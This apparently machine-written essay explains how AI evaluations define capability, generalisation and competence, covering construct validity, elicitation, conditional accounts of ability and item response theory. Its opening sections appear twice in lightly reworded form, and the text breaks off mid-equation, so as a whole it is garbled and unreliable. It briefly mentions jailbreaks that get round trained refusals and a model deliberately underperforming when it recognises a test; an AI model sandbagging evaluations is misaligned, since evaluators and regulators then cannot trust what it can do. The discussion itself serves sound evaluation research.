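# How AI evaluations define capability, generalisation and novelty, and how the definitions change the results

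## From a test score to a claim about ability

AI evaluations are tests of what artificial intelligence systems can do, how they tend to behave and how they affect people. Most now cover large language models, programs that learn from huge collections of text and respond to requests with text, computer code or commands to other software. Developers publish test results when they release a model, businesses use them to choose a product, and regulators use them to judge whether a system is safe to deploy. The public mostly hears the results as claims about ability, such as that a model "can reason", that it "generalises" to problems unlike those it learned from, or that it has produced something "novel".

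People who know the same systems well disagree sharply over such statements. Nguyen (2026) reports in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that one research team thought GPT-4, a language model from 2023, could reasonably count as an early and incomplete form of general intelligence, while the computer scientist Yann LeCun puts current systems below a household cat. Nguyen attributes the disagreement to the two sides using "intelligence" for different things, such as performance or the ability to plan. He adds that settling whether a system reasons or generalises takes experiments as well as clearer vocabulary. The disagreement is therefore partly about words and partly about facts, and separating the two requires knowing how a score is produced.

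### The links of the chain

A benchmark is a set of tasks and a rule for scoring the answers. People usually want the score to tell them about something they can't observe directly, such as a model's reasoning. Psychologists call such an unobserved quality a construct. To measure a construct, a tester has to choose an observable stand-in for it by specifying the tasks, the conditions and the scoring method. This procedure is the operationalisation of the construct. Construct validity is the degree to which the resulting score supports claims about the construct.

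*Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) borrows a fuller scheme from the social sciences, where researchers have spent decades measuring things like democracy and ideology. It starts from the background concept, which is the loose set of meanings a word carries. Researchers narrow this to an explicit definition, build an instrument to fit the definition, and use the instrument to get measurements. *Position* argues that machine-learning researchers often go straight from the background concept to the instrument, so nobody can say exactly what they have measured. One of its examples is "mathematical reasoning", which the MATH benchmark relates to problem-solving ability and the FrontierMath benchmark relates to what AI might contribute to mathematical research. A model could do well on MATH and badly on FrontierMath without any contradiction.

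Using a test involves many smaller decisions. The tester picks the problems, the answer format and the marking rule. A language model also needs a harness, a program that feeds it the task, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. Someone must also decide how much effort to put into elicitation, which means getting a system to show its best performance through prompts, tools or further training.

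Nine countries and the European Union have issued joint guidance on these decisions, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026). It recommends marking every model's answers the same way, but whether every model should get the same prompt depends on the question being asked. A prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about what the model could do with a better one. However, a tester who tunes the prompt on the final test questions may fit it to those questions and misjudge the model, so the guidance asks for separate questions for tuning and for the final run. Results also depend on how the tester combines repeated attempts. The average over attempts, the majority answer and pass@k (the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct) are different quantities, and a model can look strong on one and weak on another.

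The last step is to infer an ability from the score. *New Report*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the American standards institute, distinguishes two things a score of 90% can mean, even before anyone mentions reasoning. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the exact questions in the test. Generalised accuracy is performance on the larger population of similar questions, and it is more uncertain because a different draw of questions would have produced a different score. Two models can therefore differ reliably in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. If a model's training data contains test material or close copies of it, which is called contamination, the score is still correct for the familiar questions but is no longer good evidence of performance on others.

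Wallach and colleagues suggest keeping the definition of an ability separate from the instrument that measures it, which makes it clearer how to assess an objection to a test. Someone who says the marking program rejects correct answers is objecting to the instrument, and inspecting the program could support their case. Inspecting it won't help someone who objects that research-level problems are not what "mathematical reasoning" means, because they disagree with the definition.

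### One model, three verdicts

Suppose a developer tests a model on 100 school-level arithmetic word problems, and the model solves 90. A second team rewords every problem, keeping the numbers and the required steps the same, and the model solves 60. A third team uses the original wording but gives the model a calculator, and it solves 95. Suppose also that everyone agrees to count 80 as a pass.

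| What "can do arithmetic" means | Result that counts | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Average score: solves most problems as written | 90 | Can do arithmetic |
| Stable score: solves a problem in either wording | At most 60 | Cannot do arithmetic |
| Best score with tools: solves most problems with a calculator to hand | 95 | Can do arithmetic |

The first two teams could publish honest papers whose titles contradict each other, and each would accept the other's numbers.

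If a problem counts towards the stable score only when the model solves both versions, the results of 90 and 60 put that score between 50 and 60, depending on how far the two sets of solved problems overlap. The model fails anywhere in that range. Averaging over all 200 versions would give 75, which is also a fail, but by a smaller margin. The score with tools measures the model and the calculator together, so an employer who wants the accounts done would accept it, but a teacher who wants to know whether a pupil can add would not.

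A loss of 30 problems is too large to put down to luck, but the calculator's gain of five could be chance. Even if the calculator corrected five wrong answers and caused no new errors, a standard paired test gives about a 6% probability of a split that one-sided by chance. As an estimate for all problems of this kind, the score of 90 has a margin of error of roughly six points either way.

Why the score fell from 90 to 60 is a factual question, but we can't answer it from the three numbers alone. The model may have seen the original problems in training, or it may be sensitive to phrasing. Or the second team may have reworded the problems clumsily, making them harder for anyone. Testing the model on new problems in the original style would help check for memorisation, since a model that had memorised the old problems should do worse on the new ones. Giving the original and reworded problems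 to a group of people would show whether the rewording made them harder for people too.

GSM8K, a widely used benchmark of grade-school maths word problems, raises the same issues in practice. Its creators gave their model a calculator so that arithmetic errors would not be mistaken for failures of reasoning. Models scored markedly lower on a newer set of similar questions, which Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, take as a likely sign of contamination. They recommend adding reworded questions and building the treatment of calculation into the benchmark so that scores do not depend on each tester's set-up. They consider GSM8K a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school maths questions, and are uneasy only about extending the result to logical reasoning.

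### How carefully benchmark builders make these choices

That discussion of GSM8K is part of a larger review that Bean and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. They started with 46,114 papers from six major conferences between 2018 and 2024, filtered them by keyword and with the help of a language model, and had 29 experts read the 445 that introduced a language-model benchmark.

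Of these papers, 78.2% define the phenomenon they set out to measure. The experts judged 47.8% of those definitions contested; "harmlessness" is a typical example. Some evidence of construct validity appears in 53.4% of the papers, and 16.0% use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), a critical essay on AI evaluation, cites the same review for the finding that more than half of benchmarks have a contested definition or none. The two figures are compatible because the 47.8% covers only papers that offer a definition, and adding the papers without one brings the share above half. The essay also calls many benchmarks "largely useless", a much harsher judgement than the review's own on GSM8K.

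The figures on definitions are less reliable than their decimal places suggest. To check consistency, pairs of experts independently read a sample of 46 papers. They agreed 54% of the time on whether a paper explicitly defines its phenomenon, a yes-or-no question on which coin-tossing would give 50% agreement, so I would not rely on the 78.2% at all. Agreement was also modest on whether a paper assesses its benchmark's validity, the question behind the 53.4%. The bar for that question was low, since a suggestion that the design better captures what users intend could count as evidence.

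## From a test score to a claim about ability

AI evaluation is the testing of artificial intelligence systems to find out what they can do, how they tend to behave and how they affect people. Most of it now concerns large language models, which are trained on huge collections of text and answer requests with text, computer code or commands to other software. Developers publish test results when they release a model, businesses use them to choose a product, and regulators use them to judge whether a system is safe to deploy. The public mostly hears the results as statements about ability, such as that a model "can reason", that it "generalises" to problems unlike those it learned from, or that it has produced something "novel".

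People who know the same systems well disagree sharply over such statements. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) compares some of their views. One research team thought that GPT-4, a language model from 2023, could reasonably count as an early and incomplete form of general intelligence. The computer scientist Yann LeCun ranks current systems below a household cat. Nguyen argues that they are looking at different things, such as performance or reasoning, and calling them all "intelligence". He adds that clearer vocabulary alone cannot settle whether a system reasons or generalises, because that also takes experiments. The disagreement is therefore partly verbal and partly factual, and separating the two requires knowing how a score is produced.

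### The links of the chain

A benchmark is a set of tasks and a rule for scoring the answers. People usually want to use the score to learn about a quality they can't observe directly, such as a model's reasoning. Psychologists call such a quality a construct. To measure one, a tester has to choose something observable to stand in for it. The chosen tasks, testing conditions and scoring method are the construct's operationalisation. Construct validity is the degree to which the resulting score supports claims about the construct.

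Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, borrow a fuller scheme from the social sciences, where researchers have spent decades measuring things like democracy and ideology. Researchers start with the background concept, the broad set of meanings that a word carries. They narrow this to an explicit definition, build an instrument to fit it, and use the instrument to get measurements. Wallach and colleagues complain that machine-learning researchers often go straight from the background concept to the instrument, so nobody can say exactly what they have measured. For example, MATH's creators relate "mathematical reasoning" to problem-solving ability, while FrontierMath's creators relate it to what AI might contribute to mathematical research. A model could therefore do well on MATH and badly on FrontierMath without any contradiction.

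Choosing a test also involves many smaller decisions. The tester picks the problems, the answer format, the marking rule and the harness, which is the software around a model that gives it the task, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. Someone must also decide how much effort to put into elicitation, which means getting a system to show its best performance through prompts, tools or further training.

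Government bodies from nine countries and the European Union have issued joint guidance on these decisions in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026). It says that every model's answers should be marked the same way, but whether every model should get the same prompt depends on what the test is meant to find out. If a prompt suits a model badly, testers learn little about what the model could do with a better one. But a tester who tunes the prompt on the questions used for the final score may fit it to those questions and misjudge the model, so testers should use separate questions for tuning. The result also depends on how testers combine repeated attempts. The average over attempts, the majority answer and pass@k (the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct) measure different things, and a model can look strong on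 one and weak on another.

A score of 90% can mean two things, even before anyone mentions reasoning. *New Report*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the American standards institute, calls them benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the exact questions in the test. Generalised accuracy is performance on the larger population of similar questions, and it carries more uncertainty because a different sample of questions would have produced a different score. Two models can differ reliably on the first measure but not on the second. Contamination, the presence of test material or close copies of it in a model's training data, leaves the score correct for the familiar questions but makes it poor evidence of performance on others.

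Wallach and colleagues see a practical benefit in keeping the links separate, because it distinguishes disputes about a definition from disputes about an instrument. If someone objects that research-level problems are not what "mathematical reasoning" means, they are disputing the definition, and inspecting the marking program won't settle the matter. Inspection could support an objection to the instrument, such as the claim that the program rejects correct answers.

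### One model, three verdicts

Suppose a developer tests a model on 100 school arithmetic word problems, and the model solves 90. A second team rewords every problem, keeping the numbers and the required steps the same, and the model solves 60. A third team uses the original wording but gives the model a calculator, and it solves 95. Everyone agrees that 80 out of 100 is a pass.

| What "can do arithmetic" means | Result that counts | Verdict |
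|---|---|---|
| Average score: solves most problems as written | 90 | Can do arithmetic |
| Stable score: solves most problems in both wordings | At most 60 | Cannot do arithmetic |
| Best score with tools: solves most problems with a calculator to hand | 95 | Can do arithmetic |

The first two teams could publish honest papers whose titles contradict each other, and each would accept the other's numbers.

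If the stable score counts a problem only when the model solves both versions, then results of 90% and 60% put it between 50% and 60%, depending on how far the two sets of solved problems overlap. The model fails anywhere in that range. A team that averaged over all 200 versions instead would report 75%, which is also a fail but by a much smaller margin. The score with tools raises a different difficulty, because it measures the model and the calculator together. It would satisfy an employer who wants the accounts done, but not a teacher who wants to know whether a pupil can add.

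A loss of 30 problems is too large to put down to luck, but the calculator's gain of five could be due to chance. Even if using it corrected five answers and spoiled none, a standard paired test gives about a 6% probability of such a one-sided split by chance. As an estimate for all problems of this kind, the score of 90 has a margin of error of roughly six points either way.

The three numbers don't settle the factual question of why the score fell from 90 to 60. The model may have seen the original problems in training, it may be sensitive to phrasing, or the second team may have reworded the problems so clumsily that anyone would find them harder. New problems in the original style would help test the first possibility, since a model that had memorised the old problems should do worse on new ones. Giving both versions to a group of people would expose clumsy rewording.

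GSM8K, a widely used benchmark of grade-school word problems, raises the same issues in practice. Its creators noted that arithmetic errors could distort the results, so they gave their model a calculator. Models scored markedly lower on a newer set of similar questions, which Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, take as a likely sign of contamination. They recommend adding reworded questions and specifying in the benchmark how calculation is handled, so that scores do not depend on each tester's set-up. They judge GSM8K a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school maths questions, and are concerned only when people extend the result from "maths problems" to "logical reasoning".

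### How carefully benchmark builders make these choices

That discussion of GSM8K comes from a much larger review that Bean and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. They started with 46,114 papers from six major conferences between 2018 and 2024, filtered them using keywords and a language model, and had 29 experts read the 445 that introduced a language-model benchmark.

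Of these papers, 78.2% define the phenomenon they set out to measure. The experts judged 47.8% of those definitions contested, with "harmlessness" a typical example. Some evidence of construct validity appears in 53.4% of the papers, and 16.0% use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), a critique of AI evaluation, cites the same review for the finding that more than half of benchmarks have a contested definition or none. This is compatible with the 47.8%, because that figure leaves out the papers without a definition, and adding them brings the share above half. The critique's conclusion that many benchmarks are "largely useless" is much harsher than what Bean and colleagues say about GSM8K.

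The figures on definitions are less reliable than their decimal points suggest. To check consistency, pairs of experts independently read a sample of 46 papers. They agreed 54% of the time on whether a paper explicitly defines its phenomenon, a yes-or-no question on which coin-tossing would give 50% agreement. The 78.2% figure therefore deserves very little weight. A definition that one expert finds and another misses is also unlikely to guide how anyone reads the score. Agreement was also modest on whether authors assess their benchmark's validity, the question behind the 53.4% figure. The standard for that question was low, since a suggestion that the design better captures what users intend could count as evidence.

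The experts found a paper's claims consistent with the scope of its own definition in 435 entries and inconsistent in 18, and they agreed with each other on this question 93% of the time. A vague definition is easy to stay within, but if the finding holds, much of the overreach must happen afterwards, when other people repeat the score without the definition. The review covers only peer-reviewed conference papers, so it leaves out the tests that AI companies build and publish themselves.

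Official bodies have begun to respond. The joint international guidance includes much of Bean and colleagues' checklist, starting with a precise definition of what the test should measure. In January 2026 the US institute NIST released its own draft practices for comment, and conceded in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge".

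In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings to see whether the benchmarks measure what their builders intended. Two benchmarks that measure the same thing should rank the models in much the same order, and benchmarks that measure different things should agree less. Safety benchmarks that share a label often correlated only weakly. Capability benchmarks often failed to separate different abilities, and a reasoning test could agree with a knowledge test about as well as with another reasoning test. Accuracy on BBQ, a set of questions about social bias, correlated more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, yet recent commercial model releases often report no other bias test.

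Desai and colleagues point out that when two tests with the same label disagree, either may be faulty, or both may be sound measures of different things. High correlations are also ambiguous. The openly available models in the study range from half a billion to 685 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and if larger models do better at everything, reasoning and knowledge scores will rise together even if the abilities are distinct. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) argues for stating in advance how an ability such as reasoning should relate to other abilities, so that results like these can count for or against the claim that a model has that ability.

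### Who tests, and what for

Which definition people adopt depends a good deal on what they want from a test. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025) sorts more than 125 evaluation papers into six traditions. Benchmark builders, who account for 57% of the sample, want a ranking, so they give every system the same test and report an average. Safety evaluators want assurance that a system will not do harm, so they look for the worst case, though failing to find one proves little. Psychometricians, who specialise in measuring mental traits, want a score that reflects an underlying ability and therefore predicts performance outside the test. Cognitive scientists often want an explanation, and design tasks to check one hypothesis about how a system arrives at its answers. Two smaller groups are engineers who seek guaranteed limits on a system's behaviour and social scientists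 who run trials of what people achieve with AI help. None of the six traditions is specific to creativity researchers, who ask whether a product is new. Shared vocabulary can hide the differences between groups. A regulator deciding whether a model is safe to release and a firm deciding whether it can take over a job both ask for "capability evaluations". For the invented model above, the regulator would have reason to look at the 95, and the firm, if its customers phrase things in their own way, at the 60.

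## Capability as what a system can be brought to do

A regulator deciding whether a developer may release a model has to consider everyone who will use it, including people prepared to spend months trying to make it do harm. Safety evaluators therefore define a capability as the most that a system could do for a determined user. A score from one prompt and one set-up falls well short of measuring that. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, describes a capability claim that does not say how the capability was elicited as "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

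On this view, a success is stronger evidence than a failure. A model that has once written a working attack on a piece of software is capable of writing one, even if it failed a hundred times before. Those failures could have come from a clumsy prompt, a missing tool or too little time, any of which a determined user could fix. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, note that people have often drawn unsuspected abilities out of models, sometimes long after release. By then it may be too late to act, because a developer can't recall a model that anyone can download.

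METR (2024), a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, tells evaluators to use the highest-performing version of a model they have. It separates "spurious" bottlenecks, which testers can easily fix, from "real" ones with no obvious fix. How much effort evaluators should put into drawing out a model's capabilities depends on whom they are worried about. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's rule that elicitation should reflect the resources of the people who might misuse the model, but criticises the developer for giving little detail about those resources.

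### The conditional analysis

"The most a system could do" needs some limits, because a system can produce almost anything by luck. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, imagine a program that picks every word at random. It has some chance of producing any text that a good language model could, yet very few claims about what it "can do" are true. Requiring reliable success across many questions rules out this kind of luck. Harding and Sharadin take the resulting definition to be the one AI researchers work with, namely that a model can do a task if it does the task reliably under at least some conditions.

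They think this is still too generous, because a model can succeed by coincidence. Suppose a prompt tells the model to output 57 whatever the question, and the question is 23 + 34. The model gives the right answer without adding, and a tester who supplied the right number each time could get the model a perfect score. Real tests have similar problems. BERT, an early language model, did well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another, largely through shortcuts such as checking for shared words. Its performance fell when researchers tested it on examples built so that the shortcuts gave wrong answers.

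The philosophers Harding and Sharadin repair the definition by making it conditional, as many philosophical accounts of human ability do. On their account, a model can do a task if, under some set of background conditions, its output reliably succeeds across questions when that output is best explained by its being directed at the task. Put crudely, the model would reliably succeed if it "tried".

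An output counts as an attempt at addition when addition explains it better than the alternatives do. "Trying" here implies nothing about intentions. Harding and Sharadin propose a behavioural test, in which the output should change when the tester changes the numbers and stay the same when the tester changes only the wording, say from "23 + 34" to "the sum of 23 and 34". The output need not be correct, so a model can try and fail. The test is loose, since a model that multiplied the numbers would also pass. Harding and Sharadin therefore want evaluators to look for changes that separate the rival explanations. Changing 23 + 34 to 24 + 33 would separate addition from multiplication, because the sum stays at 57 and the product changes. They concede that behaviour alone may not show which explanation is right, and that researchers may have to look inside the model.

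An evaluator who follows this account puts many questions to the model under several sets of conditions, discards the outputs that aren't attempts, and looks for conditions in which the remaining answers are reliably right. Suppose a model refuses 70 of 100 questions and gets 28 of the other 30 right. Its ordinary score is 28%, but 93% of its attempts are correct.

The evaluator keeps the task and the model fixed throughout the search. Fixing the task means fixing which questions belong to it and what counts as success. Harding and Sharadin identify the model with its architecture and parameters, which together make up a function that takes a list of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every possible next token a score. The prompt, the rule for choosing among high-scoring tokens and any content filters are background conditions, which the evaluator may vary. Harding and Sharadin admit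 that this boundary is largely a convention. An evaluator who wants to know what a model can do in a particular product also keeps fixed everything that the product's users can't change. For a chatbot on a website, that usually leaves only the prompt to vary.

They set no figure for "reliably". The threshold depends on the ability, and for something like producing hate speech, a single case may be enough to cause concern. The safety evaluators' rule that one success outweighs many failures can therefore still apply, but only to abilities where a single success matters that much. Reliability also depends on how many outputs the evaluator has discarded. A 93% success rate on 30 attempts is weaker evidence than the same rate on 100, particularly if the model attempts only the easy questions.

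Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) put parts of the scheme to more practical use in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*. They draw on it for their list of what an evaluation should specify, including the exact model version, settings, tools and computing budget.

### Refusals, bad prompts and further training

Refused requests are fairly easy to deal with, because a refusal isn't an attempt and so isn't counted. Developers commonly teach models to refuse through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts a model towards outputs that people prefer. Harding and Sharadin argue that for most abilities this training changes how often a model tries, but not how likely it is to succeed when it tries. They point out that a little further training undoes the refusals, and that "jailbreaks", prompts written to get round them, still produce the harmful output.

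The example also shows why evaluators separate capability from propensity, which is what a system tends to do when left to itself. A model may be able to write fluent hate speech but almost never do so. Its propensity matters for estimating how often ordinary users will meet hate speech, while its capability matters to someone worried about a determined propagandist. To capture propensity, Harding and Sharadin recommend measuring and reporting how often a model tries. A content filter that blocked every harmful output would mask the model's ability to write hate speech without removing it.

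The definition has more trouble with a model trained so well that no prompt could get it to attempt hate speech. The model might still succeed if it tried, so the definition credits it with the ability, although most people would say that the training had removed it. Harding and Sharadin offer an amendment from the literature on human ability, which requires that some action leading to the result be practically available. For a language model, availability means the probability of producing a text that counts as that action. The amendment gives the intuitive answer that the model lacks the ability, but I doubt this would reassure a regulator if the developer also published the parameters, since other people could then retrain the model.

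Failure on a badly worded prompt is only weak evidence that a model lacks a capability, because the definition requires only that the model succeed under some set of conditions. On this account, adding a few solved examples to a prompt helps the model attempt the right task, whereas asking it to write out its reasoning raises its chance of success once it is attempting that task. When comparing two models, Harding and Sharadin would find the best prompt for each instead of giving both the same one. The requirement that the model be trying to do the task rules out prompts that contain the answer.

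An ability that appears only after fine-tuning, a further round of training on chosen examples, is harder to attribute to the original model. Fine-tuning alters the parameters, so Harding and Sharadin count the result as a different model, whose success isn't direct evidence about the old one. They accept it as indirect evidence when the extra training is very small compared with the original training, since a little training might bring out an existing ability but is unlikely to create one from nothing.

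Recent experiments suggest that very little training can be enough to elicit a capability. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs*, from 2025, reports that training on 29 worked solutions recovered substantial reasoning performance in a model with 32 billion parameters. Versions with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters gained little or got worse. Since the examples were the same, most of what made the difference must have been in the larger model already. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, also from 2025, reports that adjusting only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half the performance gap between a model and its fully fine-tuned version. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters hold 200 bytes, about as much as two sentences of text.

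Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, try to put a number on the difference between eliciting an ability and teaching one. They start from the fact that a model which predicts an answer confidently needs few bits of information to encode it, and one that is surprised by it needs many. Their measure adds up the bits needed for each training answer just before the model learns from it, then subtracts what the finished model would need for the same number of new answers:

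excess description length = (total bits for *n* training answers, each encoded before the model trains on it) − *n* × (average bits per new answer for the finished model)

On 1,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each, an even guess has a loss of two bits per question. A model that needs one example to learn the answer format, and is then right and certain every time, has an excess of about two bits. If the loss instead falls steadily from two bits to zero over the 1,000 questions, the excess is about 1,000 bits. If the answers are random, the model can learn nothing that helps with new questions, and the excess is near zero. The excess can turn negative if training continues until the model memorises those answers and becomes confidently wrong about new ones.

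*Bits That Count*, a 2026 paper that applies the measure to real models, finds that eliciting an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level of performance. In many cases, a single example unlocked a large share of a model's best performance. A small excess is therefore good evidence that the model already had the ability, but a large excess is harder to interpret because the measure depends on the training method. An inefficient method might need many examples to elicit an ability that a better method would elicit with few.

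### Competence, performance and tests built for people

Cognitive scientists draw a related distinction, which comes from the linguist Noam Chomsky, between competence, the underlying capacity, and performance, what someone does on a particular occasion. A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or perform badly despite being competent because of panic. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, reword the distinction so that it doesn't presuppose a human mind. They define performance as how closely behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and competence as the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions.

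Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers separate performance from ability in only one direction when they study language models. When a model succeeds, researchers look for a trick, but when it fails, they tend to conclude that it lacks the ability. Millière and Rathkopf call the second habit "auxiliary oversight" because it overlooks obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested.

To test a model's grasp of grammar, a tester can ask which of two sentences is better, "every child has studied" or "every child have studied", and have the model reply with a number. The tester can also check which sentence the model rates as more probable, without asking it anything. Hu and Frank, whose experiments Millière and Rathkopf describe, found that comparing the probabilities often gives better results. A model can track grammar but fail at the extra task of answering a question about it. Something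 similar happens with false-belief tests, which check for an understanding that other people can be mistaken. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a model unable to answer such a test in the required format may still show the relevant competence in the probabilities it gives to different endings.

Unequal conditions can also distort comparisons with people. One team found that humans beat language models at matching subjects with verbs in deeply nested sentences, but the humans had received instructions, training and feedback, and the models had received none. When the researcher Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences more deeply nested than any in the human test.

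A model may also need more computation than the test allows. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can repeat its internal processing before answering. It had to complete a sentence saying that someone needed larger jars for home-made lamps because something was too big. After a few rounds of processing the model chose "jars", which makes no sense, but after more rounds it switched to "glow sticks", the correct answer. One process inside a network can also interfere with another. Researchers studying small networks trained on a type of arithmetic found that a network could develop a general method and still do badly on new problems until later training removed the answers it had memorised.

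A determined defender could use explanations like these to excuse any failure. A dispute over letter puzzles shows how hard it can be to tell a valid explanation from an excuse. In these puzzles, the solver is told, for example, that ABC becomes ABE and must work out what MNO becomes. Language models had matched or beaten average human performance on such puzzles, but Lewis and Mitchell found that they did worse when the alphabet was shuffled. They concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues, who had reported the original success, replied that a shuffled alphabet requires counting letter positions, which models do badly without a tool such as a code interpreter.

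Millière and Rathkopf suggest a causal criterion for such cases, under which a demand is auxiliary if the failure comes from parts of the system that play no role in its normal successes. This can be tested, though doing so may require examining the model's internal workings. A simpler check would be to print each letter's position in the prompt. Webb and colleagues' explanation that difficulty with counting causes the failures would be more plausible if scores recovered, and hard to maintain if they didn't. Neither result would settle the question for someone who regards keeping track of an unfamiliar order as part of reasoning by analogy, because that person disagrees about the definition of the ability being tested.

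*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) questions the habit of excusing people's mistakes as slips while counting a model's as evidence of incompetence. If interference inside a model sometimes causes grammatical errors, it may be fair to discount some of those too. Otherwise, researchers should also count human errors made under matched conditions.

Millière and Rathkopf also object to "mechanistic chauvinism", the assumption that a model lacks real competence whenever it solves a problem differently from a person. They would call a model with a general method for addition competent, even if no human adds that way. They accept human thought as a place to start looking for competence, but not as a set of conditions that every competent system must meet, even though humans are the only undisputed example of thinking with language.

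However, cognitive scientists would not credit a model with competence in arithmetic if it looked up every sum in a giant table, because it couldn't handle new ones. Capability in the safety evaluator's sense differs from this competence, because memorised instructions for making a poison are as dangerous as instructions the model worked out for itself, even though they are no evidence of competence in chemistry. Harding and Sharadin's account is compatible with both judgements, because it allows that a system relying on memory may lack the general ability but still have a specific one wherever it meets only familiar cases.

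### Why "not found" doesn't mean "absent"

If capability is the most that anyone could get a system to do, the best performance found so far is only a lower bound on it. Testing can therefore show that a system has a capability, but not that it lacks one. In May 2026, more than 100 researchers, developers and officials from 13 countries met in Singapore to set priorities for AI safety research. Their joint statement says that the worst behaviour found in testing is only a lower bound on the worst harm a model could do, so most risk evaluations tend to underestimate that harm. It adds that tests can't yet rule out a given harmful capability.

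Repeated failure on a test doesn't show that a model lacks a capability. If a model fails 300 independent attempts at a task, a tester can be about 95% confident that its success rate is below 1%, but only with that prompt, those tools and that amount of computation. Even a 1% rate could be too high, because at that rate a person who could make 500 independent attempts and recognise a success would have a better than 99% chance of getting at least one. A model may also deliberately underperform when it recognises that it is being tested, so even careful testing could miss what it can do.

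The best reply is that a regulator only needs to know whether the people it is worried about could get the model to do something harmful with the time, money and skill they have. This is a narrower question than whether the model lacks the capability altogether, and a search that fails with at least the same resources is evidence that they couldn't. METR's *autonomy evals guide* aims for a level of elicitation that a small, experienced team could manage within a month. METR expects this to make important oversights less likely, because the team corrects easily fixable failures as it goes, but warns that the work may take a lot of labour.

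The results of such a search can still go out of date as people discover better prompts, tools and training methods. METR has outlined research to inform a "safety margin", an allowance for improvements that come after the test. A margin is sensible, but its size has to be based largely on past improvements, so one unusually good new technique could exceed it.

Evaluators can also try harder than most attackers would to bring out a capability. The Singapore statement mentions testing versions of a model without trained refusals, and making small changes to a model's parameters or internal activity. Fine-tuning goes further. Failure after a serious attempt to train a model on the task is much better evidence of inability than a failed prompt. Success after heavy training is more ambiguous, since the training may have taught the ability. But if anyone can download and retrain a model, its ability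 to learn a dangerous task with little training is itself a reason for concern.

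## Capability as a trait inferred from scores

Psychometricians treat a capability as a hidden trait that helps to produce every score, good or bad, and they infer it from the scores instead of looking for the best performance that anyone can get out of a system. This requires a theory of how the trait produces scores, which they express as a statistical model. Two evaluators with the same answers but different theories can therefore disagree about what a system can do.

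Jo and Wilson (2026), in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, argue that AI evaluators already rely on theories of capability but rarely state them. They contrast language models with a program that detects a rare disease. It is clear that a capable detector finds the disease when it is present and avoids false alarms. Accuracy is a poor measure of this, because a program that always answered "healthy" would nearly always be right. There is no equally clear definition of capability on MMLU-Pro, a broad benchmark of knowledge and reasoning, where a single question may require remembered facts, command of language and several kinds of reasoning.

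### Three theories of a test score

Classical test theory, which dates from the early twentieth century, is the simplest:

observed score = true score + error

The errors average to zero and don't depend on the true score, so the average over enough equivalent tests approaches the true score. Jo and Wilson point out that almost every AI benchmark follows this theory in practice by reporting an average. An average gives every question the same weight, whether or not the question distinguishes strong models from weak ones.

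Item response theory, which underlies many adaptive school and college tests, starts from the single question. In its common form, the chance of a correct answer is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*aθ* − *b*)))

Here *θ* is the test-taker's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is its discrimination, meaning how sharply the chance of a correct answer rises with ability. That chance is 50% when *aθ* equals *b*, rises towards 100% as ability increases and falls towards zero as difficulty increases. Ability is now a parameter that the evaluator has to estimate, and it need not match the percentage of correct answers.

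Cognitive diagnostic models replace the single ability with a list of skills, each of which the test-taker has either mastered or not. Someone first has to draw up a table showing which skills each question requires. The chance of a correct answer is then

P(correct) = 1 − *s* with the required skills, or *g* without them

The slip rate *s* allows for careless mistakes, and the guess rate *g* allows for luck and shortcuts. The sum 3 + 4 − 1 requires both addition and subtraction. If *s* is 10% and *g* is 20%, a model that has mastered only addition has a 20% chance of getting it right, and one that has mastered both has a 90% chance. Another version of the theory suits questions that can be answered using any one of the listed skills.

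### Two models with the same score

Suppose two language models answer the same four questions. All four have a difficulty of zero, but the first two discriminate sharply between stronger and weaker models, and the last two barely do. A model with an ability of 1 has an 88% chance of answering each of the first two correctly and a 62% chance on each of the last two. For a model with an ability of −1, the chances are 12% and 38%.

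| Question | Discrimination (*a*) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | Right | Wrong |
| 2 | 2 | Right | Wrong |
| 3 | 0.5 | Wrong | Right |
| 4 | 0.5 | Wrong | Right |

Classical test theory gives both models 50%. Item response theory weights each correct answer by the question's discrimination, which gives Model A a total of 4 and Model B a total of 1. The best estimate of ability is the value of *θ* at which the expected total equals the actual one:

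4 / (1 + exp(−2*θ*)) + 1 / (1 + exp(−*θ*/2)) = actual total

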